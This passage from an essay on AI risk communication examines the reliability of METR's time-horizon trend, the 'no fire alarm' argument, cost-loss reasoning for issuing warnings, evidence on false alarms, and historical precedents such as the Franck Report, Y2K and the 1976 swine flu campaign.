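The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out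 that METR gave the harder tasks to more able people, which would affect the doubling time. The human times are especially weak for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

Even someone who works with the graph can guess too low. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but Cotra had raised the forecast in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published that March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. This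 is only one person's experience, and it isn't a case of exponential growth bias, because Cotra had calculated with doublings throughout but assumed they would take longer.

### Whether the doubling will last, and where it applies

The mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria found would be to expect five hours after 14.4 months while assuming that the doubling continues. A person who doubts that the world will change as quickly as METR's graph may instead doubt that the doubling will continue, and a good fit to past data cannot settle that question. METR found that an exponential curve matched its data much better than a straight line did. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential in its early stages, and METR notes that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

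It is also unclear whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. So a model can go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on the tasks, so a score that rises steadily will appear on METR's graph as repeated doubling. If so, a person who feels that AI is improving at an even pace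 and one who says that it is improving exponentially may have observed the same thing.

The tasks are unlike most work. A computer can score them, and the people METR timed started without background knowledge, much as a new employee would. METR says that an eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean AI can do a day of an experienced professional's job, let alone automate all jobs. Its researchers found that AI models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields are easy to check, so companies can more easily train models by rewarding correct ones.

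METR's November report included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are getting better at this kind of work. Faisal writes that METR rated one of the latest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR had too few such tasks to say how fast models would improve.

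The writer and investor Ramez Naam compared METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs on their own employees' work. In Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are 33 times shorter at OpenAI than an extrapolation of the trend would suggest, and 41 times shorter at Google. Faisal reports the actual lengths as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam estimated the METR figures from the models' scores on an index of other tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a smaller gap would still matter.

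Despite a gap of this kind, practical ability may be growing as fast as ability on METR's tasks. If AI were always 33 times worse at real work than at those tasks, but doubled at the same rate on both, it would reach the same level at real work about five doublings later, or 18 months at the current pace. METR's research on other subjects supports this possibility, since it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. Four months is too short to tell whether the gap is constant or widening.

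Growth in AI's abilities also doesn't translate directly into economic growth. If AI could do half of an office's work instantly and none of the other half, the office could at most double its output, whether the time horizon on the first half was 16 hours or 1,600. Todd's forecasts could therefore underestimate test scores and still be right about the economy.

### Smoke in a waiting room

People may understand the trend and still not act on it. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, a 1968 paper by the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, describes what people do when a danger is visible but ambiguous. Columbia University students came for an interview about urban university life and filled in a questionnaire while they waited. Smoke then began entering through a small vent in the wall, and the experimenters watched for six minutes to see whether anyone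 would report it.

Of 24 students who were alone in the room, 18 reported the smoke. When each student instead sat with two actors instructed to ignore it, only one student in ten reported it. The experimenters also ran eight groups of three ordinary students, and someone reported the smoke in only three groups (38%), although it became thick enough to make people cough. If each student had acted independently, with a 75% chance of reporting, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

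The usual explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which each member of a group privately has doubts but takes the others' calm to mean they have none. Each student looks around discreetly before reacting, and because the others are doing the same, everyone sees a room full of calm people.

The students might have suspected a fire and hidden their fear, or the calm around them might have persuaded them that there was no fire. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. In a passage that Grace (2021) quotes, they report that the students who stayed put all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

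People who hide their fear may need only a sign that others share it, which the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to provide. Those who sincerely believe there is no danger also need evidence that they are wrong.

The experiment was small, and the smoke was harmless. Since then, many others have tested how bystanders affect people's willingness to help. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found that the effect is weaker when the situation looks dangerous. People might therefore react sooner to AI if they clearly saw it as dangerous, though this would not help while the signs remain ambiguous.

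### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, six years before he called for a worldwide moratorium. He argued that nothing will do for artificial general intelligence what a fire alarm does for a fire. The argument has five premises:

1. People who see an ambiguous sign of danger in company hold back for fear of looking foolish, and mistake this reluctance for uncertainty about the danger.
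2. A fire alarm releases them by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody loses face by leaving, even though most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence of a fire.
3. Until general AI is actually running, people will be able to dispute every sign that it is close, so no sign will release them as an alarm does.
4. The feeling of uncertainty will therefore last until very near the end, however much AI improves.
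5. People who wait for that feeling to go away before they act will act too late or not at all.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should act on the evidence they already have. He borrowed an illustration from Stuart Russell, who had observed that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, nobody would think it sensible to wait before preparing.

Most of the essay defends the third premise. Yudkowsky gave historical cases in which even the inventors did not know how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less, because an invention arrives when the best-informed people are ready, not when the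 average expert is. These cases show that an invention may feel about as distant to an expert when it is two years away as when it is fifty years away. They do not show that general AI is near, since, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, people also said "fifty years" when that was correct.

He also thought that researchers judge how far away general AI is by how hard their own work feels, and that it will always feel hard because they are paid to work on hard problems. When a machine does something that people had taken for a sign of general intelligence, people can reasonably conclude that the task was easier than it looked. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, much of what people learned was that a machine could play chess well without being intelligent in other ways.

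A panel of well-known researchers at a conference had mostly agreed that general AI was far off when Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively made suggestions, including a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that their confidence about the distant future was not based on any detailed model of progress.

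For the first premise, he offered a thought experiment. Readers first imagine believing that there is a 50% chance of general AI within some number of years, and feeling too uncertain to act. They then imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier, their hesitation was not really about the date, because the probability has not changed.

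### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, agreed with about half of the essay but not with its account of alarms. She argued that fire alarms do not reliably work as the second premise requires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, the person who was alone got up to investigate, while those with actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do, and then readily obeyed a person in a vest. This is especially a problem for the idea of common knowledge, because people who know that others sometimes ignore alarms cannot be sure, when they hear one, that everybody else thinks it is time to go.

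Grace suggested several other reasons why alarms help. They wake people and alert those in other rooms who have not noticed the fire. They give a nervous person a reason to cite besides a personal impression. In schools and large institutions, staying inside means conflict with whoever is in charge, so leaving is no longer a sign of fear. The noise is also unpleasant enough to drive people out whatever they believe. Each of these effects can be weak or strong and can act on one person at a time, so none depends on the whole group changing its mind at once.

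Grace also pointed out that people have often acted on risks without such a moment. Scientists and governments responded to damage to the ozone layer and to the risks of genetic engineering after a few worried people had persuaded others, though some scientists objected until the end. In ordinary life, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person agrees, and a third goes to look. Embarrassment slows this down but rarely stops it, and one ally can be enough to overcome it. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people often repeated a group's obviously wrong answer, but they found it easier to give the right one when somebody else had done so first.

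She was not sure that shame about fear explains the smoke experiment. Many harmless actions, such as wearing a cape or correcting a professor's equation, are equally hard to do in front of others, so people may dislike standing out for any reason. The groups may also have been right and the lone students too anxious, since there was no fire.

### How much of the argument survives

Events since 2017 support Grace on the fourth premise. Yudkowsky thought it might become acceptable to talk about general AI arriving in ten or fifteen years, but only when the signs were blatant and the end was very near. By 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. If the end was not near, concern grew much earlier than his argument implied. No single discovery had settled the question for everyone, but ChatGPT gave worried people something to point to, and each prominent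 signatory made it easier for the next one to sign.

The third premise has held up better. Experts still disagree widely about how far AI will advance by 2040, and informed people can dispute evidence such as METR's graph. If the events of September 2026 acted as an alarm, they did so without any agreement that general AI had arrived, which would count against this premise too. Yudkowsky's fifth premise does not depend on the comparison with fire alarms. People who put off a decision until everyone agrees may wait too long, whether agreement comes suddenly, gradually or never.

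Grace's advice was more moderate than Yudkowsky's. She did not think the lack of an alarm was a reason to act on a danger people did not otherwise believe in. She advised them to keep judging the evidence and to allow for the likelihood that the conversation around them is too relaxed. People can also build an alarm. Real alarms work because somebody decided what should set them off and what people should do when they ring, and did so before there was any smoke or any reason to look afraid. A government could do the same for AI by deciding now which test result would require it to act.

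The remaining disagreement is largely about speed. Grace conceded that the usual process of gathering evidence and slowly raising concern did not look obviously adequate. Suppose people take two years to get from first feeling uneasy to making a decision. In that time, time horizons would grow about elevenfold if they double every seven months, or about a hundredfold if they double every 3.6 months.

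## Choosing when to warn: the costs of speaking early, late or wrongly

If institutions take years to respond to a danger, people who see it coming have a reason to warn early. But the earlier they warn, the weaker their evidence and the more likely they are to be publicly wrong. Weather forecasters face a similar choice with only hours or days to spare, and they have a simple rule for making it. For AI, the rule shows which numbers matter most, but it can't determine when to warn because nobody knows most of the numbers it requires.

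### When a warning is worth its cost

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain the *cost-loss rule* with Aesop's fable. When a shepherd boy cries wolf, the villagers run to help and lose working time worth C. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose sheep worth L. If the probability of a wolf is p, they lose pL on average by staying at home, so the boy should cry wolf when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

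In Roulston and Smith's analysis of the boy who cried wolf, responding to a warning costs $60 for an hour's work by six villagers, and a wolf would otherwise kill three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his warnings could be *false alarms*, meaning warnings that are not followed by the harm they announce, without his having made any mistake.

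The boy in the fable has to decide at once. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the rule to people who can wait for better information. For example, the organiser of an outdoor event on Saturday can cancel cheaply on Thursday or wait for Friday's forecast, when cancelling would cost more. The organiser needs to know the chance of rain and how much the forecast is likely to change by Friday. If no plausible change would alter the decision, the organiser gains nothing by waiting.

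Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new technology will do serious harm. A warning and the public's response to it would together cost 5 units. If the harm is coming, a warning now would prevent 100 units of it, but a warning in a year would prevent only 40. By then everybody will know whether the harm is coming, so waiting avoids the risk of a false alarm.

| Choice | If the harm is coming (20%) | If it is not (80%) | Average value |
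|---|---|---|---|
| Warn now | 95 | −5 | 15 |
| Wait a year, then warn only if necessary | 35 | 0 | 7 |
| Warn now, if a false alarm costs 10 more in credibility | 95 | −15 | 7 |

Warning now is worth 15 units on average, compared with 7 for waiting. Waiting avoids wasting 5 units on a false alarm, but it gives up 60 units of protection in the one case in five where people need it.

Now suppose a false alarm also does k units of harm, because the warner loses credibility and people take the next warning less seriously. The chance of a false alarm is 80%, which reduces the value of warning now to 15 − 0.8k. Waiting becomes the better choice once k exceeds 10, only a tenth of the harm that an early warning could prevent.

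The result also depends on how quickly the chance to act disappears. If a warning in a year could still prevent more than 80 units of harm, waiting would be better even with no loss of credibility. But if people knew no more in a year than they do now, waiting would be worth only 3 units.

For AI, people disagree about almost every number in this example. Researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from nearly zero to more than half. L, the loss a warning would prevent, depends on whether anyone acts on the warning and whether the action works. If nobody acts, L is zero even when the threat is extinction. This undercuts the argument, made by some people, that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny probability of it justifies a warning.

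The harm from a mistimed or mistaken warning is also uncertain. Publishing an open letter takes little money, but if governments responded by halting AI research for no good reason, people would wait longer for new medicines. And if Yudkowsky is right that informed people will be able to dispute every sign until general AI is running, waiting a year may teach them little. Only the loss of credibility has been studied in a body of experiments and surveys, which are about weather forecasts rather than AI.

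### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Meteorologists call a loss of response after false alarms the *cry wolf effect*. Roulston and Smith calculated the best threshold for warning under the simple assumptions that forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and that the share of people who respond equals the probability at which forecasters issue a warning. If they warn at 10%, for example, one person in ten responds. When responding costs very little compared with the harm, the ordinary rule is to warn at almost any probability, but with this loss of response the best threshold is about 58%. Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

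Roulston and Smith chose that relationship between threshold and response because it was the simplest, and wrote that the real one is poorly understood. When they assumed instead that confident forecasts were rare and the audience was very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced total costs by less than 5%. If confident forecasts are rare, a forecaster who waits for strong evidence may almost never issue a warning.

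Tornadoes provide the best data, since about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different shares of false alarms between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had roughly equal effects on casualties. The weather service therefore could not have saved lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

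These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a warning in their county and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions. However, the actual share of false alarms did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. People may lose the habit of responding even if they don't keep count of false alarms, or these counties may differ in some other way.

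Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings, in four surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the average in their counties was nearly 90%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to take precautions. Most people felt relieved when no tornado came, and 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time. But people may not do what they say in a survey, and false alarms were so common in nearly all these counties that the counties differed little.

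Experiments and reviews have not settled whether false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings, while *Socio-meteorology* (2021) calls this cry wolf effect "still debatable". According to *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a single false alarm usually does not reduce later response if people understand why it happened, but repeated ones can. People who warn about AI can probably be wrong once and still be heeded if they explain why, but they can't count on that if they are wrong every few years.

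Still, AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make false alarms more damaging. One official agency issues tornado warnings, everyone knows within hours whether a tornado came, and people only have to go indoors. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and their forecasts can take years to prove wrong. The public may not remember who predicted what. If so, a careless forecast also damages the credibility of more careful people, so the person making it has too little reason to hold back. A professor who fears ridicule has too much reason to hold back, because the professor bears the embarrassment of a false alarm while everyone shares the benefit of a correct warning.

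Roulston and Smith suggest that forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties by giving a probability and leaving the decision to others. A forecaster who gives only a warning assumes that everybody has the same costs and losses. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon do most junior legal work. A labour ministry would have ample reason to start collecting better statistics, which cost little, but a student two years into a law degree might reasonably carry on.

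### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

People who wait for better evidence about a technology may no longer be able to do much about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes a passage in which he wrote that people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

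Officials in a city with suburbs built around the car, for example, know a lot about traffic and exhaust fumes, but they can't easily move the houses. In the worked example, the fall from 100 to 40 units represents this loss of control. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated share-trading tool. Regulators may need to step in before the flaw has done much damage, because intervening may no longer work by the time they have complete information.

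*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He recommended making decisions that people can correct later and keeping several technical options open to avoid depending on any one. He also preferred systems made of many small units to a few huge, expensive ones, which are harder to abandon.

People who warn about AI can ask for more or less, depending on how strong their evidence is. Someone with weak evidence can ask governments to measure what AI systems can do, or to prepare an off-switch of the kind MIRI proposed. These measures do little damage if the danger proves imaginary, so a lower probability of danger is enough to justify them. An indefinite worldwide halt would do far more damage, so it needs either better evidence or a much larger expected harm from AI.

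*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma has been less disabling than Collingridge's starkest statement of it suggests. Rich countries were able to clean up car exhaust after putting millions of dirty cars on the road because scientists understood how the pollution caused harm. Civil aviation became very safe because a modest number of competent organisations run it, with several layers of protection against any one failure.

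The article also lists risks that have been harder to manage, including those with newly identified causes, those that depend heavily on how people react to a technology, and those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. AI seems to fit all three descriptions. Regulators who act late can catch up only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. A government can still help unemployed clerks late, though they will have suffered in the meantime, but it could do nothing after people had lost control of a superintelligence. So the case for speaking early is strongest for the most extreme harms, even though the evidence for them is weakest.

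### When a warning looks mistaken afterwards

If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, many of them will conclude that the warning was wrong because the harm never appeared. This *preparedness paradox* is a real problem for people who give good warnings, but people who gave bad ones can also use it as an excuse. The American campaign against swine flu in 1976 and the repair of the world's computers before 2000 both ended with critics asking whether the alarm had been justified, though for different reasons.

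In February 1976, laboratories found a flu virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It had passed from person to person and infected more than 200 of them. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account of what followed, since David Sencer then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC). The government's vaccine advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible, that people under 50 had no antibodies, and that for once there was time to make enough vaccine. They also had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew the virus in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for months.

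The CDC recommended offering the vaccine to the whole population. In its memo, it used reasoning similar to the cost-loss rule, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, Congress approved $137 million, and the programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks.

The pandemic never came, but doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 in all, although later researchers disagreed about whether the vaccine was responsible. Officials stopped the programme in December, and a new health secretary dismissed Sencer the following February. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* notes that some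 people blamed the episode for a lasting loss of public confidence and for changes in willingness to seek vaccines.

This was a false alarm, not an example of the preparedness paradox. Nobody ever found the virus outside Fort Dix, and it had stopped spreading before the vaccinations began, so the campaign can't have prevented a pandemic. Sencer and Millar still defend the decision, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They had their own reputations to protect, but they are right that a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

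A better criticism is that officials rejected one adviser's proposal to make the vaccine and store it. This would have kept most of the advantage of the early warning and spared people the side effects unless the virus reappeared. But officials feared that if it did, it would spread faster than they could vaccinate people.

The year-2000 computer bug is closer to a true case of the paradox. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem. When the date arrived, hundreds of faults occurred, but none caused serious disruption. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the effort had been justified.

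But the committee also reported two facts that suggest some of the spending was unnecessary. Countries that had started their repairs late had few problems too, which the committee found "somewhat surprising". Forecasters had also expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, at least 2,000 times the 0.001% failure rate that tests in late 1999 pointed to.

The committee suggested that late starters had learned from other countries' repairs and had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders knew. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, added that there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because people were embarrassed to talk about it. The warnings probably prevented many real faults and also led people to fix things that would have worked anyway, but we don't know the proportions.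 According to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*, the world spent $300 billion to $500 billion. Those who had worried about the bug "slouched away in shame", and nobody looked closely afterwards at whether the money had been well spent.

A warning is easier to judge later if the people who give it state in advance what they expect to happen where nobody acts. Countries that prepared late for the Y2K computer bug provided a rough comparison of this kind. Governments could similarly compare regions with different policies on AI and jobs. No such comparison would be possible for human extinction, because it would affect every country.

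### A dated forecast about office jobs

In May 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The forecast runs to 2030, so it has not failed yet, but there has been little sign of it coming true. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, who leads the company's economic research, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market.

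The headline goes too far, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was predicting the future. Still, almost a quarter of the five years had passed by then. If the losses were steady, more than a tenth of entry-level office jobs would already have gone, and economists could hardly have missed that. If the losses instead doubled every year until they reached half in 2030, only 3% or 4% would have gone, which would be much harder to detect. McCrory's observation is therefore strong evidence against steady losses but only slight evidence against accelerating ones. Unfortunately, people could confirm that losses were accelerating only when there was little time left to prepare.

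*Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a policy essay from June in which Amodei argued that large and lasting job losses were quite likely even if people tried to mitigate them. He asked for better labour statistics, insurance for workers whom AI forces into lower-paid jobs, and tax breaks for companies that keep their staff. If demand for human labour fell permanently, he wanted governments to provide a universal basic income. This order is sensible under uncertainty, since the statistics are useful whatever happens and governments can delay the expensive measures until there is evidence for them. But if governments adopt the tax breaks and employment holds up, the preparedness paradox will apply, and people will argue for years about whether Amodei was wrong.

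Later versions of the warning are harder to check. In September 2026, Anthropic set out three scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its headline figure, which covers four years, from these scenarios. That figure is a share of all white-collar jobs, so it can't be compared directly with the original warning about half of entry-level ones. Scenarios help people plan, but a set of three is hard to prove wrong unless its makers say how likely each one is.

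In November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported Amodei's warning that AI could replace some entry-level office jobs within five years. "Some" is a much weaker claim than "half". And if the five years began with that report, they would end in late 2031, about a year and a half after the original deadline. A forecast that is always five years away can never be tested. Anyone who wants to keep the public's trust would do better to name a year, give a probability, and say in advance what would count as a failure.

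Other dated forecasts have had mixed results. Wiener was roughly right about when factory layoffs would come but wrong about lasting mass unemployment, and the heads of AI companies in Todd's review tended to expect things too early. Marcus Williams estimated a 70% risk of human extinction by 2029. If humanity is still here then, many people will count the estimate as a false alarm, although it allowed a 30% chance of survival. People who forecast extinction can lose credibility this way but can't gain any by being right, because nobody would be left to give them credit.

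### Reasons for saying nothing

Some people who take the danger seriously think that even an accurate, well-timed warning may do harm, for example by attracting money to the technology. Anyone who announces that machines will soon do most human work is also telling investors that the technology could be profitable. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up general AI, by interesting many people in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Musk, who had himself warned about AI, helped found OpenAI.

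This objection was strongest when few investors had heard of general AI. Companies now advertise their own progress, sometimes using warnings as marketing, so investors are unlikely to learn anything new from another open letter. The objection still applies to the early warnings, which may well have done more to start the industry than to make it careful.

Warnings could also speed up a race between countries. A government that learns that AI will decide the balance of power may try to build it first, much as fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American bomb program. The usual reply is that governments have reason to hurry if they are warned that a rival will have powerful AI, but not if they are warned that nobody will be able to control it, because then there is no advantage in building it first.

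Campaigners can't control which half of the message a government acts on, but there is some evidence that officials can follow this second argument. In the survey of American national security professionals, most thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough to affect whether the country should keep pushing for leadership. However, they were answering a questionnaire, and might decide differently if they believed China was about to overtake the United States.

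A public warning may also divide people by party, as happened with climate change in the United States. Once voters associate a cause with one side, the other side may reject it whatever the evidence. But politicians are likely to take positions on AI anyway once it affects enough voters, and silence would leave others to define the issue. Allies in both parties are probably easier to find before either party has taken a position. The organisers of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* tried to do this by recruiting Steve Bannon alongside people who disagree with him on most other issues, though nobody yet knows whether such alliances last.

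Someone who finds these objections convincing could still warn officials and researchers in private, as MIRI did for most of its history. A private warning avoids some of the risk of a public false alarm and gives political parties less to fight over. But it doesn't lead voters to put pressure on politicians, and each official who hears it may not know how many others are worried. Keeping quiet in public doesn't always protect a speaker's reputation, either. Lim and colleagues review research in which tornadoes that struck without warning reduced people's trust in the weather service, as false alarms did.

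## What earlier technologies show about early warnings

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb warned officials in private, without success. Biologists worried about genetic engineering and chemists worried about spray cans went public instead, and the United States had binding rules within three years. Climate scientists also went public, but more than thirty years passed before any treaty required countries to cut emissions. The cost of acting explains these differences better than the strength of the evidence, which was weakest for genetic engineering, where people acted fastest.

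The dates in the table are partly a matter of judgement, especially for climate change, which has no single moment of discovery or first harm.

| | First credible evidence | First public warning | First visible harm | First binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | 1939 | August 1945 | August 1945 | 1946 (US law), 1963 (test-ban treaty) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971–73 | 1974 | None | 1976 (US research rules) |
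| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1974 | 1985 | 1977 (US spray-can ban), 1987 (treaty) |
| Climate change | 1896–1979 | 1965 | Disputed, but claimed by 1988 | 1997 (treaty) |

### The atomic bomb

In early 1939, physicists found that splitting a uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others, so a chain reaction might be possible. Newspapers speculated about uranium bombs until the American government made the research secret. By June 1945 its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, was weeks away from a first test. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the project's Chicago laboratory on 2 June about a government committee's conclusions. Seven staff members, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a reply nine days later.

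Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about. They argued that the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists abroad knew the basic physics and Russia was very likely to have uranium. They also argued that having more bombs than a rival would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. Without an international agreement, they warned, an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned of the weapon.

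The committee's recommendation depended on whether such an agreement was possible, and it could not be sure. If it was possible, the committee thought the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Otherwise, it thought even a demonstration would be a mistake, because other countries would join the race later if they had to guess whether the weapon worked.

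The Franck Report's forecasts were good, though too cautious about the technology. Franck and colleagues thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. They also expected that in ten years a bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, but the one dropped on Nagasaki two months after the report had about that force.

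Almost nobody could read the report, because it was a secret document in six copies and the Espionage Act prohibited showing it to anyone without authorisation. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), describes how military censors later inked out a sentence and changed a claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times. Five days after the report, four senior physicists who advised the government rejected the idea of a demonstration. In the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

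Franck's committee had hoped that Americans would oppose using the bomb, as they opposed using poison gas. But in a Gallup poll that August, 85% approved. By then the bomb seemed to have ended the war, so the poll can't show what people would have said in June.

Once the secret was out, the scientists organised quickly. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. Others formed a federation and lobbied Congress against a bill they thought would give the armed forces too much control of atomic energy. They largely won, and a 1946 law created a civilian commission. They did not get international control, which mattered more to them. The United States proposed a plan to the United Nations in 1946, the Soviet Union rejected it, and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests worldwide came only in 1963. The public believed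 the scientists once they could speak freely, but by then the arms race they had predicted was already beginning.

### Recombinant DNA

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA from different organisms that scientists have joined. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, other researchers found a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

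In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. The signatories admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated the potential risk that worried them. They also proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause.

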